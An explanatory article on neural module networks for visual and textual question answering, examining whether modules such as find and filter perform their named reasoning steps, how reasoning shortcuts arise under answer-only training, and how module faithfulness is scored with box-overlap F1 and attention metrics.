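# Do the modules of a neural module network do what their names say? Faithfulness, capacity and labelling cost

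## What is a neural module network, and what does its program promise?

A neural module network is a neural network that answers a question by turning it into a small program and running that program. Each step of the program is a module, a function that is usually learned from data. Modules have names such as find, filter and count, which state the one reasoning step that the designers intend each module to perform. Researchers first built these networks for visual question answering, in which a system answers a question in ordinary language about a picture, and later extended them to questions about paragraphs of text. Most other networks for visual question answering process every picture and question through the same fixed stack of layers, whose intermediate values have no readable labels. A module network instead selects and arranges its named modules to suit each question.

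The network consists of a parser, which translates the question into a program (many papers call it a layout), and an executor, which runs the program on the picture or the text. The program is a tree in which each module passes its output to the module above it, and the top module outputs the answer. In the usual notation, square brackets hold the words a module receives from the question, and round brackets hold the outputs it receives from other modules.

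### One sentence, step by step

Take the sentence "All the dogs are black", which the network must judge true or false of a picture. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, translate it into this program:

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

The program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs, and checks whether the two numbers are equal. Suppose the picture shows three dogs, two black and one white, next to a black bag. Before any module runs, an object detector draws boxes around the things in the picture. The find and filter modules each output a list with one probability per box, which is the probability that the box belongs in the result. Subramanian and colleagues use 36 boxes per picture, but this example needs only four, in the order black dog, black dog, white dog, black bag.

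| Step | Expected output |
|---|---|
| `find[dogs]` | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| `count(find[dogs])` | 3 |
| `filter[black](find[dogs])` | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))` | 2 |
| `equal` | False |

The find module joins a vector for the word "dogs" to a vector that describes one box, and learned weights turn the pair into a score for that box. The filter module scores each box for "black" in much the same way, then multiplies that score by the probability from find. The bag may score very high for "black", but the product is 0 because find gave it 0. The white dog got a 1 from find and ends up with roughly 0 because its score for "black" is low.

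In its simplest version, count adds up the probabilities. Its output is not a bare number but a bell curve centred on the sum, which the network converts into a probability for each whole number from 0 to 72. The equal module then adds up, over every whole number k, the chance that both counts are k:

P(equal) = Σₖ P(first count = k) × P(second count = k)

If the bell curves have a standard deviation of 0.25, a sum of 3 gives a probability of about 95% for 3 and about 2% each for 2 and 4. For sums of 3 and 2, P(equal) is about 0.04, so the network answers False. If the third dog were also black, both sums would be 3 and P(equal) would be about 0.91.

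This arithmetic uses probabilities rather than yes-or-no decisions so that a small change in any box's probability produces a small change in the final answer. A training algorithm can then work backwards from an error in the answer to the weights that contributed to it. This process, called end-to-end training, adjusts the whole tree at once to make the final answer more accurate. The find and filter modules learn their behaviour this way, while equal is a fixed formula with nothing to learn. Every program that contains a find step uses the same find weights, whatever word is in the brackets, and designers rely on this sharing to push find towards one general skill. But the training algorithm doesn't use the name "find", which is there for human readers.

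### How the programs came to be learned

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the idea in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015). They observed that "where is the dog?" shares one part with "what color is the dog?" and another with "where is the cat?", so a network assembled from reusable pieces could exploit the overlap. They ran each question through an off-the-shelf grammatical parser and applied fixed rules to the resulting tree. Words at the bottom became modules that produce an attention map, a grid of numbers over the picture with high values where the named thing appears. Modules higher up shifted or combined these maps, and the module at the top turned the last map into an answer. They trained all the modules together and expected each one's specialisation to arise "naturally from the training objective".

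Even then, Andreas and colleagues combined the modules' prediction with that of a second network that received only the question. This second network could learn, for example, that "brown" is a reasonable guess for the colour of a bear when the picture is poor.

A year later, the same group's *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016) made the choice of program part of the learning. The grammatical parser proposes several candidate programs, and a learned scorer picks one. The scorer learns by reinforcement (trial and error), and its reward is high when the chosen program leads the modules to give the right answer a high probability. The system needed only questions, answers and something to ask about, which could be a photograph or a database of United States geography. A footnote compares the system's programs with the logical formulas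 of linguistics but adds that "the behavior of the primitive functions here is itself unknown."

End-to-end module networks removed the grammatical parser from the finished system. In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) trained a recurrent network, which processes sequences, to read the question and write the program one module at a time. For each module, the network also weights the words of the question, and the weighted mix replaces the fixed word in the brackets. Learning the programs and modules together from scratch was hard, so the network first learned to copy programs produced by an expert procedure, then explored other programs through reinforcement learning. On CLEVR, a test set of questions about computer-drawn scenes, accuracy was 69.0% without any expert programs, 78.9% after copying, and 83.7% after copying and exploration.

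Those gains concern the choice of program. Hu and colleagues chose the modules' names to fit each module's inputs, outputs and "potential functionality", but they noted that training does not restrict what a module does. Other groups varied the modules' internal design. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) used a single generic template, while *Transparency by Design* (2018) used modules that must output a mask over the picture.

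### What the training data contain

Four datasets supply most of the evidence on whether modules do what their names say.

- CLEVR, by Johnson, Li and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, has 100,000 rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders and about a million generated questions, each with its program.
- GQA, by Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, has 113,000 photographs with annotations of their objects, attributes and relations, and 22 million generated questions, again with programs.
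- NLVR2, by Suhr, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs*, has 107,292 examples in which a system must decide whether a human-written sentence is true of a pair of photographs.
- DROP, by Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DROP*, has 96,567 human-written questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, many of which require counting, sorting, addition or subtraction.

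The datasets differ in how much of the reasoning they label, so they support different kinds of supervision. Answer supervision means training on questions and final answers only. In the dog example, the network would receive the picture, the sentence and the label False. Program supervision adds the gold program, which an annotator or the dataset's makers consider correct. Here, the program specifies finding dogs, filtering for black, counting twice and comparing the counts, but not which boxes contain dogs. Module-output supervision adds labels for the outputs of individual modules, which for `find[dogs]` would be 1, 1, 1, 0.

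Prices rise in the same order, at least where people write the questions. Suhr and colleagues paid an average of 18 cents per example for NLVR2's sentences and true-or-false labels, and Dua and colleagues spent about $60,000 on all of DROP. Neither amount covered programs. To train module networks on NLVR2, Subramanian and colleagues had to derive programs for 26,311 training examples from step-by-step breakdowns that crowd workers had written for another project. They took labels for the outputs of find and filter from GQA's annotated photographs, since NLVR2 has none. For DROP, they had programs for only 4,000 of the roughly 77,000 training questions, all produced by heuristic rules.

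CLEVR is an exception because software generates each scene and question, so the correct program and the correct output of every step are available without extra labelling. But its scenes contain only three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and traceability

Readers will find the dogs program a sensible account of how to check the sentence, which makes it plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that confusing the two is dangerous, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but does not describe how the model reached the prediction.

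Faithfulness has a weak and a strong form. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) defines the weak form, behavioural faithfulness, as requiring only that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the strong form, explanatory faithfulness, as the extent to which the explanation's intermediate values closely match the model's on the given inputs. A network that answers False to the dogs sentence meets the weak standard on that picture. To meet the strong standard, it must also produce values close to 1, 1, 1, 0 at find and 1, 1, 0, 0 at filter.

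Subramanian and colleagues apply the strong standard to module networks and call it module-wise faithfulness, the degree to which each module's output matches what a person would expect from its name and arguments. They test with the gold program so that a parser's mistakes do not count against the modules.

This definition is in tension with one of Jacovi and Goldberg's own rules, that human labels should play no part in judging faithfulness because they record what people think a model should do. The rule seems too strict for module networks, because their explanations consist of ordinary words. `find[dogs]` is a claim about dogs, and a person who draws boxes around the dogs is specifying what the claim means rather than guessing how the model reasons. The objection still partly holds, because the score drops in the same way whether `find` misses a dog half hidden behind a sofa or performs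 `filter`'s operation, and only the second failure departs from the intended reasoning.

Traceability, a more practical property, is the ability to follow an answer, or an error, back to the module that produced it. It is a large part of the appeal of modular systems. *LRTA* (2020), which presents a question-answering system with four modules, says its developers can "easily locate the error" by checking each module's output. *Explain Before You Answer* (Ke, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), a survey that now covers work up to June 2026, makes a similar case for step-by-step visual reasoning in general, including newer systems in which a large language model plans the steps. It argues that intermediate outputs show how a decision was reached and allow targeted debugging.

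According to *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), systems that join neural networks to explicit reasoning are typically interpretable by design when the reasoning stays small enough and both parts give the symbols the same meaning. Even then, a trace shows how the symbols led to the answer, but not how the neural part arrived at the symbols. Suppose the network wrongly answers True because find gave the white dog a 0. A reader can trace the mistake to find only if its numbers stand for "dog". If they stand for "black dog", 0 was the correct output, and the fault lies in how the modules divided the work.

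The program therefore promises that someone who has the picture and the program, but has never seen the network run, should be able to predict the outputs in the table above and come close to the network's own numbers. Early work tended to take this for granted. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* reports that swapping a single module, such as "left" for "right", drastically changed the answer and the part of the picture that mattered to it, and concludes that the modules "do in fact perform their intended functions". Such a swap shows that a module affects the answer, but not that its output is the one its name describes. Jacovi and Goldberg treat any statement that a model is interpretable by design as a claim to verify. When Subramanian and colleagues checked the outputs one module at a time, they found that modules trained on answers alone often did not match their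 names.

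## Why can the answers be right while the modules do something else?

Training on answers alone changes a module only according to how its output affects the final answer. If two sets of module outputs lead to the same answer, this training does not favour the set that matches the modules' names. For most questions, a great many sets of module outputs lead to the same answer.

### One answer, many selections

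Take the question "How many dogs are there?" for a picture with two dogs and 36 candidate boxes. Suppose, for simplicity, that find gives every box either a 0 or a 1 and that count adds them up. Any two boxes then produce the correct answer, and the number of ways to choose two boxes is

36 × 35 / 2 = 630

If each dog has exactly one box, only one of these 630 selections is the right one. The other 629 give the same count.

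Because the probabilities can fall between 0 and 1, there are even more ways to reach the right count. A find module that gave all 36 boxes a probability of 1/18 would also produce a sum of 2. Subramanian and colleagues describe a similar case, in which 20 boxes at 5% each add up to a count of 1, although none of them is likely to belong in the result.

The error signal doesn't distinguish between these solutions either. Suppose the sum is 1.5 and should be 2. Raising any box's probability by 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1, so the find module gets the same signal to raise the probability for every box, whether or not the box contains a dog. Once the sum is 2, the signal disappears.

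NLVR2's true-or-false labels carry even less information. In "All the dogs are black", filter keeps some or all of the boxes that find selected, and the sentence is true if it keeps them all. Each of the 36 boxes can be in neither list, in find's list only, or in both, so there are 3³⁶ possible pairs of lists. The label True is compatible with the 2³⁶ pairs (about 69 billion) in which the two lists are identical. The label False rules out only those pairs, about one in two million.

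These totals overstate how much freedom training leaves the find module, because it applies the same weights to every picture. It has to follow a systematic rule that gives the right count across thousands of pictures, which rules out choosing two boxes at random. It could still choose the dogs' heads, as long as every dog in the training pictures shows its head and the detector draws a separate box around it.

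### How find can take over filter's job

The best-known systematic alternative involves two modules. The program for "How many black dogs are there?" is `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`. The table shows three ways to run it on the earlier picture, with the boxes in the order black dog, black dog, white dog, black bag. As before, filter outputs its own score times find's probability.

| Division of work | Output of find | Filter's own score | Output of filter | Count |
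|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the names say | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Find does both jobs | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Filter does both jobs | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |

In the second row, find returns only the black dogs, and filter multiplies every score by 1, which changes nothing. Subramanian and colleagues describe this as two reasoning steps collapsing into one module. The count and the list of boxes behind it are both correct. Even a label for filter's exact output would not distinguish the three rows, because that output is the product of two scores. A product of 1 requires two 1s, but a product of 0 can come from 0 × 0, 0 × 1 or 1 × 0. With 36 boxes and two black dogs, 34 boxes must get a final score of 0, so 3³⁴ combinations of scores (about 17 quadrillion) produce the same correct list.

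The `find` module can also end up doing extra work when the program has no module for a step the question needs, because an existing module then has to learn that step.

### What works against a collapse

The same find module is also used for other questions, where the collapse causes errors. The next table uses the same picture and assumes that find still returns only black dogs and filter still changes nothing.

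| Question | Program | Correct answer | Answer after the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many black dogs are there? | `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))` | 2 | 2 |
| How many dogs are there? | `count(find[dogs])` | 3 | 2 |
| How many white dogs are there? | `count(filter[white](find[dogs]))` | 1 | 2 |
| Are all the dogs black? | `equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))` | False | True |

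These errors provide a training signal against the collapse. While find returns the same boxes for every question and filter changes nothing, the second and third questions must get the same count, but the correct counts are 3 and 1. Both answers can be right only if filter removes boxes. Sharing modules does provide this benefit, as designers expect, but its strength depends on the mix of training questions. If nearly every question about dogs concerned black ones, the collapse would cause few errors and the signal against it would be weak.

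The signal from the three counting questions disappears if find can distinguish between them. It could then return black dogs for the first, all the dogs for the second and white dogs for the third, and every count would be right even though filter did nothing. The last question would be harder to fit this way, because its program runs find twice and needs a different list each time. In principle, find receives only the word "dogs" and no information about what filter will receive. In practice, Subramanian and colleagues point out that in the phrase "red car", the vector that represents "car" may already contain information about "red".

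They also show a trained network with this kind of fault. Given "All the dogs are black" and a picture in which the sentence was false, the network correctly answered False, but its find module missed one of the dogs. They attribute the miss to a collapse of find and filter. If the collapse had been complete and followed by plain addition, the two counts would have been equal and the answer True, as in the last row of the table. So either the collapse was partial or another module compensated for it. Either way, we couldn't tell from the correct answer alone that find had missed a dog.

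### Reasoning shortcuts

Neuro-symbolic learning, a neighbouring field, has a formal theory of this problem. In a typical system, a neural network extracts concepts such as "red light" or "the digit 4" from an input, and a reasoning layer applies given rules to them. The training data usually contain answers but no labels for the concepts.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) define a reasoning shortcut in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* as a concept assignment that reaches the maximal likelihood on the training set but does not match the true concepts. The likelihood is the probability the model gives to the correct answers. A shortcut therefore fits the training answers as well as any model of the same design could, so longer training will not remove it.

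Their main illustration is a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light will stop whenever it should, because the rule treats the two concepts alike. But if engineers then put the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, it will drive on during emergencies even when there are people in the road. The multiplication inside `filter` has the same symmetry, because the product is 0 whichever of the two modules supplies the 0.

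Marconato and colleagues also tested a system with 21 such concepts on real driving scenes. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100, was 71.4 on the driving actions but only 39.4 on the concepts. Training the concept network directly on concept labels gave a concept score of 60.3, so the pictures contained enough information to do much better.

### A shortcut in digit addition

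*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives an example small enough that we can find every solution by hand. A network takes two pictures of handwritten digits, one at a time, and assigns each a digit from 0 to 9. A fixed rule then adds the two digits. The training data contain only two sums, 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2.

Write r(0), r(1) and r(2) for the digits that the network reports when it sees a 0, a 1 and a 2. To fit the training data, it needs

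r(0) + r(1) = 1
r(0) + r(2) = 2

These are two equations with three unknowns. If r(0) = 0, then r(1) = 1 and r(2) = 2, which is the intended solution. If r(0) = 1, then r(1) = 0 and r(2) = 1, which fits equally well. If r(0) were 2 or more, r(1) would have to be negative, so there are no other solutions.

| Sum | Correct answer | Answer with 0→1, 1→0, 2→1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 (in training) | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
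| 0 + 2 (in training) | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 1 + 2 (new) | 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 0 + 0 (new) | 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The second solution gets all three digits wrong but has perfect training accuracy. Adding either of the new sums to the training data would eliminate it. Adding a second task on the original pairs, such as multiplication, would also eliminate it, because 0 × 2 should be 0 but this solution gives 1 × 1 = 1. Asking whether the sum is even would not help, since the sum already determines the answer.

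Multiplication has the same role here as the question "How many dogs are there?" had for find. Marconato and colleagues (2023) prove in general that training on several tasks with shared concepts has the same perfect solutions as training on one task that combines all their rules, so a shortcut remains possible only if it works for every task.

### When do shortcuts exist?

The theory answers this by counting. Let g be the true concepts behind an example, let β be the rule that turns concepts into an answer, and let α be a relabelling that turns the true concepts into the ones the network reports. In the digit example, g could be the pair (0, 2), α(g) the pair (1, 1), and β addition. A relabelling fits the training data perfectly if

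β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

The correct relabelling, which leaves everything unchanged, always passes this test. Any other relabelling that passes and that the network can learn is a shortcut. According to Marconato and colleagues, the number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the training objective, and the design of the concept network.

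More varied data can only reduce the number of unintended solutions, since each new combination adds a condition, but some may remain even when the data cover every combination. Marconato and colleagues show this in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* for error-free data and a network flexible enough to learn any relabelling. If n combinations lead to the same answer, the network can map each of them to any of the n without changing that answer. This gives nⁿ possible mappings for that answer, and multiplying these numbers over all the answers gives the total number of perfect solutions. The total is 1, the intended solution, only if every answer follows from a single combination.

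The test case is parity, where the system sees three bits and must say whether the number of 1s is odd. Four of the eight combinations are odd and four are even, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 ways to read the bits that always give the right answer. All but one are shortcuts, which misread some of the bits. More data can't help, because the data already include all eight combinations.

A count of possible shortcuts does not show that training will end in one, so Marconato and colleagues tested whether it does in three neuro-symbolic systems, again using data that covered every combination. For each system, they collected 30 training runs with nearly perfect answers. On parity, the systems had learned a shortcut in every run. On the addition of two handwritten digits, they had learned one in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the system.

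Both figures fell to zero when the researchers made the network process each bit or digit separately. A network that sees two digits together can report a 4 and a 5 as a 5 and a 4, or as any other pair that adds up to 9, and still get the sum right. If it has to classify each digit without seeing the other, sums of two equal digits rule this out, because 3 + 3 = 6 is correct only if the network reports a 3 as a 3, and the same goes for every other digit.

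Separate processing does not guarantee faithful modules under a different rule. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to the subject, gives the example of deciding whether two bits differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still always answers correctly, because two bits differ exactly when their opposites do. The same swap changes the answer for three-bit parity, which is why it did not persist in the experiment.

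Separate processing also fails if the training data have gaps. In another of the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. One system reached an F1 score of 99.3 on the sums but only 0.2 on the digits.

In their 2026 introduction, Marconato and colleagues set out a theorem that if the count of shortcuts is zero, any model that fits the answers perfectly must have the right concepts. The theorem assumes that spreading probability across concepts that imply different answers cannot raise the reasoning layer's confidence in an answer. The common probabilistic systems meet this condition.

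Real models rarely fit perfectly, and the guarantee weakens quickly when they don't. For a network that processes k items separately, under a rule like addition, the introduction gives a limit on the concept error that grows with the k-th root of the answer error. Ignoring a constant factor, an answer error of 1% allows a concept error of about 10% for two digits. If the same formula applied to 36 boxes, the limit would be 88%, too high to guarantee much.

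### How far the theory applies to module networks

Much of this carries over to module networks. The `find` and `filter` modules act as the concept network, and the program supplies the rules. Of the 24 modules that Subramanian and colleagues list for NLVR2, 19 are fixed formulas such as `equal`, `greater`, `and` and `or`. Training on many different programs resembles training on many tasks with shared concepts, so the result about combined rules also shows what sharing `find` can and cannot achieve. The digit experiments also suggest why a `find` module that scores one box at a time should have fewer ways to go wrong than one that takes the whole picture as input. But in the NLVR2 networks the boxes are not fully separate, because each box's vector already contains information about the sentence and the other boxes.

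The 2023 analysis by Marconato and colleagues fits module networks less well when they learn part of the reasoning, because it assumes that the rules are given in advance and correct. The modules that relate one object to another are learned, some versions also learn to count, and many learn to write the program. An error in one learned part can then cancel an error in another. For example, find could select everything except the dogs, and a learned count module could subtract the number of selected boxes from 36. With two dogs, find would select 34 boxes and count would output 2. Asking "How many dogs are there?" would never expose the error, no matter how many pictures were used. If count could only add up the selected boxes, the answer would be wrong for almost any picture, which would expose the error.

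This pair would still have trouble with questions about black dogs. Count would need to receive every box that is not a black dog, including the white dogs that find left out, but filter can only remove boxes from find's list.

Shortcuts also occur in systems that learn their rules, as the 2023 analysis predicted and later work confirmed. In their 2026 introduction, Marconato and colleagues call these joint reasoning shortcuts, in which the answers are right but the concepts, the learned rules or both are wrong. They can vastly outnumber ordinary shortcuts. Labelling the concepts is also a less complete remedy here, because a system can learn the right concepts and still combine them by the wrong rules. In a module network, correct outputs from find and filter would therefore not by themselves show that a learned count module counts.

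The definition of a shortcut also assumes a model that fits its training answers as well as possible, but the module networks that Subramanian and colleagues trained on NLVR2 answer only about 70% of new examples correctly. When the find module in one of these networks misses a dog, the cause may be a shortcut, or the network may just be bad at recognising that dog.

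## How is a module's faithfulness scored?

Until 2020, researchers mostly judged modules by inspecting plots of their outputs for a few examples. Subramanian and colleagues built a test set instead. For 536 examples from NLVR2, experts drew boxes around everything that each `find`, `filter`, `with-relation` and `relocate` module in the program should select. The `with-relation` module keeps objects with a stated relation to another object, and `relocate` moves from one object to a related one, such as from a dog to its tongue. For 215 DROP questions, the team marked the stretches of text that each module should pick out.

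Every network runs the gold program during the test. The image test does not score `count`, although some versions of that module are learned.

### Matching boxes in a picture

The experts could draw a box anywhere, but a module can only choose among the 36 boxes that the object detector proposes for each photograph. Drawn and proposed boxes rarely match exactly, so the test treats two boxes as marking the same thing, or aligned, if their intersection over union (IoU) is above 0.5. IoU is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. This threshold is fairly strict. Two boxes of the same size fail to align if one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, because they share 2/3 of a box's area and cover 4/3, which gives an IoU of exactly 0.5.

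A module selects a proposed box if it gives that box a probability above 0.5. The scores are then:

precision = selected boxes that align with a drawn box / all selected boxes

recall = drawn boxes that align with a selected box / all drawn boxes

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and `find[dogs]` selects four boxes. Two fit the first dog, one fits the second, and one surrounds a bush. Three of the four selected boxes align with a drawn box, so precision is 0.75. Both drawn boxes have a match, so recall is 1, and F1 is 1.5 / 1.75, or about 0.86.

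The numerator is 3 for precision and 2 for recall, because two proposed boxes fit the same dog. Using 3 for both would give a recall of 150%. Using 2 for both would give a precision of 50%, which would count the second box around that dog as a mistake. Subramanian and colleagues also considered calculating recall by dividing by the number of proposed boxes that align with a drawn one. That would penalise a module for selecting only one of five good boxes around the same dog, and they saw no clear reason to call a module that selects all five more faithful.

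Duplicates therefore don't lower the score in this test, but they can make a count wrong. If `find` stopped selecting the bush, its F1 would be 1. It would still select three boxes for two dogs, and a `count` module that simply adds would output about 3.

In *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning*, Aissa, Ferecatu and Crucianu (2023) faced the same choice when they prepared training labels for a module network. Their "hard" matching accepts only the best-fitting proposed box for each object, while "soft" matching accepts every box above an IoU threshold. Under the hard rule, the correct output for the two dogs would contain exactly two boxes.

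The probability threshold also discards information, because probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. The earlier `find` module that reached the right count by giving every box a probability of 1/18 selects no boxes, so its recall is 0.

### How the most flexible network scored

In the most flexible network that Subramanian and colleagues tested, the `count` module is a small neural network that also receives the visual features of the boxes. The network answered 71.2% of examples correctly, half a percentage point below LXMERT, the non-modular model it builds on. Its F1 for faithfulness was 0.11.

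The highest attainable F1 was 0.89 rather than 1, because the detector sometimes proposes no box that fits the object. For `find` alone, the network scored 0.12 out of an attainable 0.89. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, yet `count` produced the correct answer, three.

On many pictures, a network in which one module simply did the work of two would score much higher than 0.11. In the earlier picture of three dogs, two of them black, a `find` module that also does the job of `filter` selects only the two black dogs, so it has a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8. The output of `filter` is perfect, although `filter` does nothing. The overall score for an example combines the boxes of all its modules. Here all four selections are correct and four of the five drawn boxes have a match, so the overall F1 is 0.89.

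The penalty depends on the picture. If `find` selected only the black dog in a picture with one black dog and nine white ones, its recall would drop to 0.1, but its precision would stay at 1 because every black dog is a dog. In the flexible network, only about 7% of the boxes that the modules selected across the test set aligned with a drawn box. This low precision fits better with modules that select boxes almost indiscriminately while `count` works out the answer from the visual features.

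### How the averaging rule changes the score

The F1 of 0.11 is an average of the scores for individual examples, so it can be much lower than the network's average precision and average recall, which were both 0.39. Suppose one example has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1, and another has the reverse. Average precision and average recall are then both 0.5, but F1 is 0.18 in each example. A module that selects too little in some pictures and too much in others produces this pattern.

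Subramanian and colleagues recalculated the scores under three other rules:

- Pooled: add up the boxes from all examples, then calculate one precision, one recall and one F1. Crowded pictures count for more.
- Per use: score each use of a module separately, with the two photographs of an NLVR2 example as separate uses.
- Lenient overlap: average by example as before, but count a selected box as an error only if it has practically no overlap with any drawn box.

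| Network | Per example | Pooled | Per use | Lenient overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible `count` | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| `count` by addition | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Graph-based `count`, pretrained modules | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Best network | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Attainable | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The graph-based `count` learns to discount overlapping boxes. The best network combines it with pretrained modules and restricts which words each module receives.

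Pooling can change the score substantially. Suppose a module finds the only dog in one picture, but in another, where it should find nine sheep, it selects nine wrong boxes. Its F1 averaged over the two pictures is 0.5, but its pooled F1 is 0.1 because only one of its ten selections is correct.

The flexible network gains most from scoring each use separately, probably because many photographs contain none of the objects a module is meant to find, and the right output is then to select nothing.

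Lenient overlap raises the best network's precision from 0.42 to 0.71, so many of its apparent errors overlapped the right object. But the rule is easy to satisfy, because a box around the whole photograph overlaps every drawn box in it and would count as correct whenever the photograph contained anything to find.

The best network scores higher than the flexible one under every rule, but its lead shrinks from more than four times under the original rule to 1.4 times when each use counts separately. To test whether chance could explain the gap, Subramanian and colleagues randomly swapped the two networks' scores on individual examples and recalculated the difference, repeating this 100,000 times. A gap as large as the observed one appeared in fewer than one trial in a thousand, and the result also held for the pooled and per-use scores.

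Smaller differences between networks are less reliable, and some reverse when the scoring rule changes. The network that counts by addition trails the pretrained graph-based one by 0.08 under the original rule but leads it by 0.01 when scored per use. For `relocate`, the flexible network scores 0.27 and the best network 0.21 under the original rule, but 0.05 and 0.11 when the boxes are pooled.

### Rare objects, small objects and grass

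Scores also vary with the object. In the error analysis by Subramanian and colleagues, `find` averaged 0.71 for dogs, which are common in NLVR2, but scored 0.29 for a barbell, 0.22 for a roll of toilet paper and 0.05 for a safety pin. These low scores may reflect poor recognition of rare objects rather than a shortcut.

The overlap rule itself is stricter for small objects. If a box 100 pixels wide is 10 pixels too far to the left, its IoU with the correct box is 90/110, or 0.82. The same error with a box 20 pixels wide gives 10/30, or 0.33, and the boxes no longer count as aligned. The boxes drawn for `relocate` covered 7% of the image on average, compared with 19% for `find` and `filter`. The attainable score for `relocate` was 0.75, the lowest of the four modules.

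Water, grass and ground, which have no obvious edges for a box to follow, also received low scores. Subramanian and colleagues report no figure for how closely two annotators would agree, so it is hard to tell how much of a low score for grass is due to the module and how much to the way the annotator drew the box.

The gold programs also add some noise. For "the right image contains a brown dog with its tongue extended", the program looks for the brown dog twice and links the results with an unnecessary `with-relation`. Training on such programs trains `with-relation` to do something other than the operation in its name.

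### Scoring attention over text

In the DROP network, a module such as `find` spreads its attention over the words of a passage, and the attention adds up to 1. Subramanian and colleagues measure how much of it lands on each stretch of text, or span, that the module should pick out. If mᵢ is the total attention on the words of span i, the score is

I = −Σᵢ log mᵢ

Lower is better. Suppose a match report mentions three touchdowns, and `find[touchdown]` puts 0.5 of its attention on the first, 0.3 on the second and 0.1 on the third. The remaining 0.1 goes elsewhere. With natural logarithms,

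I = 0.69 + 1.20 + 2.30 = 4.20

This metric can detect a collapse. For a question about the longest touchdown, `find` should select all the touchdowns, and `find-max-num` should then select the longest. If `find` selects the longest one itself, putting 0.98 on it and 0.01 on each of the others, I rises to 9.23.

A perfect module doesn't score 0, however, unless there is only one span. Separate spans must share a total of 1, and minimising I means maximising the product of their shares. The product is largest when all N shares are equal, at 1/N each, so the best possible score is

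I = −N × log(1/N) = N log N

| Number of separate spans | Best possible score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 3.30 |
| 5 | 8.05 |
| 10 | 23.03 |

A module that puts 20% of its attention on the single correct span scores 1.61, which looks better than the score for a perfect output with three spans. Subtracting N log N would remove this distortion. The earlier example would then score 0.90 and the collapse 5.93.

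*Transparency by Design* describes the same effect for images. If attention must add up to 1 across an image, a single car can receive all of it, but two cars get half each. The paper's network therefore gives each location its own value between 0 and 1, with no fixed total.

The distortion doesn't affect comparisons between networks on the same 215 questions, because the best possible score is the same for all of them. But it makes a single score hard to interpret. One DROP network, trained with programs but without labels for module outputs, averaged 11.2. Subramanian and colleagues give an attainable score for images but not for text, so we can't tell how far 11.2 is from the best possible score.

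Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, reused the DROP annotations and the metric to test a training method that encourages modules to behave consistently across related questions. The overall score improved from 46.3 to 13.0. These figures are not on the same scale as the 11.2. The 2020 figures look like averages over modules, but the 46.3 cannot be one, because no type of module in the network trained without this method scored above 30.6.

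### Tests on computer-drawn scenes

Two years before the NLVR2 test, *Transparency by Design* introduced a test for CLEVR, where correct object outlines are available without annotators. The test finds the centre of mass of the region a module highlights and checks whether that point lies on a correct object. It covered 1,000 images and 10,000 questions, but only the modules that pick out objects with a given property, such as being large or metal.

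The original network had a recall of 0.86 and a precision of only 0.41. Most errors were faint patches of attention on the empty background, and precision on the objects alone was 0.95. Later modules could ignore these patches, so training on answers had not removed them. After the team penalised unnecessary attention and used more detailed image features, recall reached 0.99 and precision 0.98.

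These results are not comparable with an F1 based on IoU, because the centre of mass shows where a region is but not how far it extends. A region centred on an object but twice as wide and twice as high passes the test, although its IoU with the object is only 1/4.

Tests of position also need a baseline for guessing. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) uses a similar "pointing game", in which the point of highest attention must fall on the named object. Always pointing at the middle of the picture scored 69.5% on one collection of photographs and 27.7% on another with more crowded scenes.

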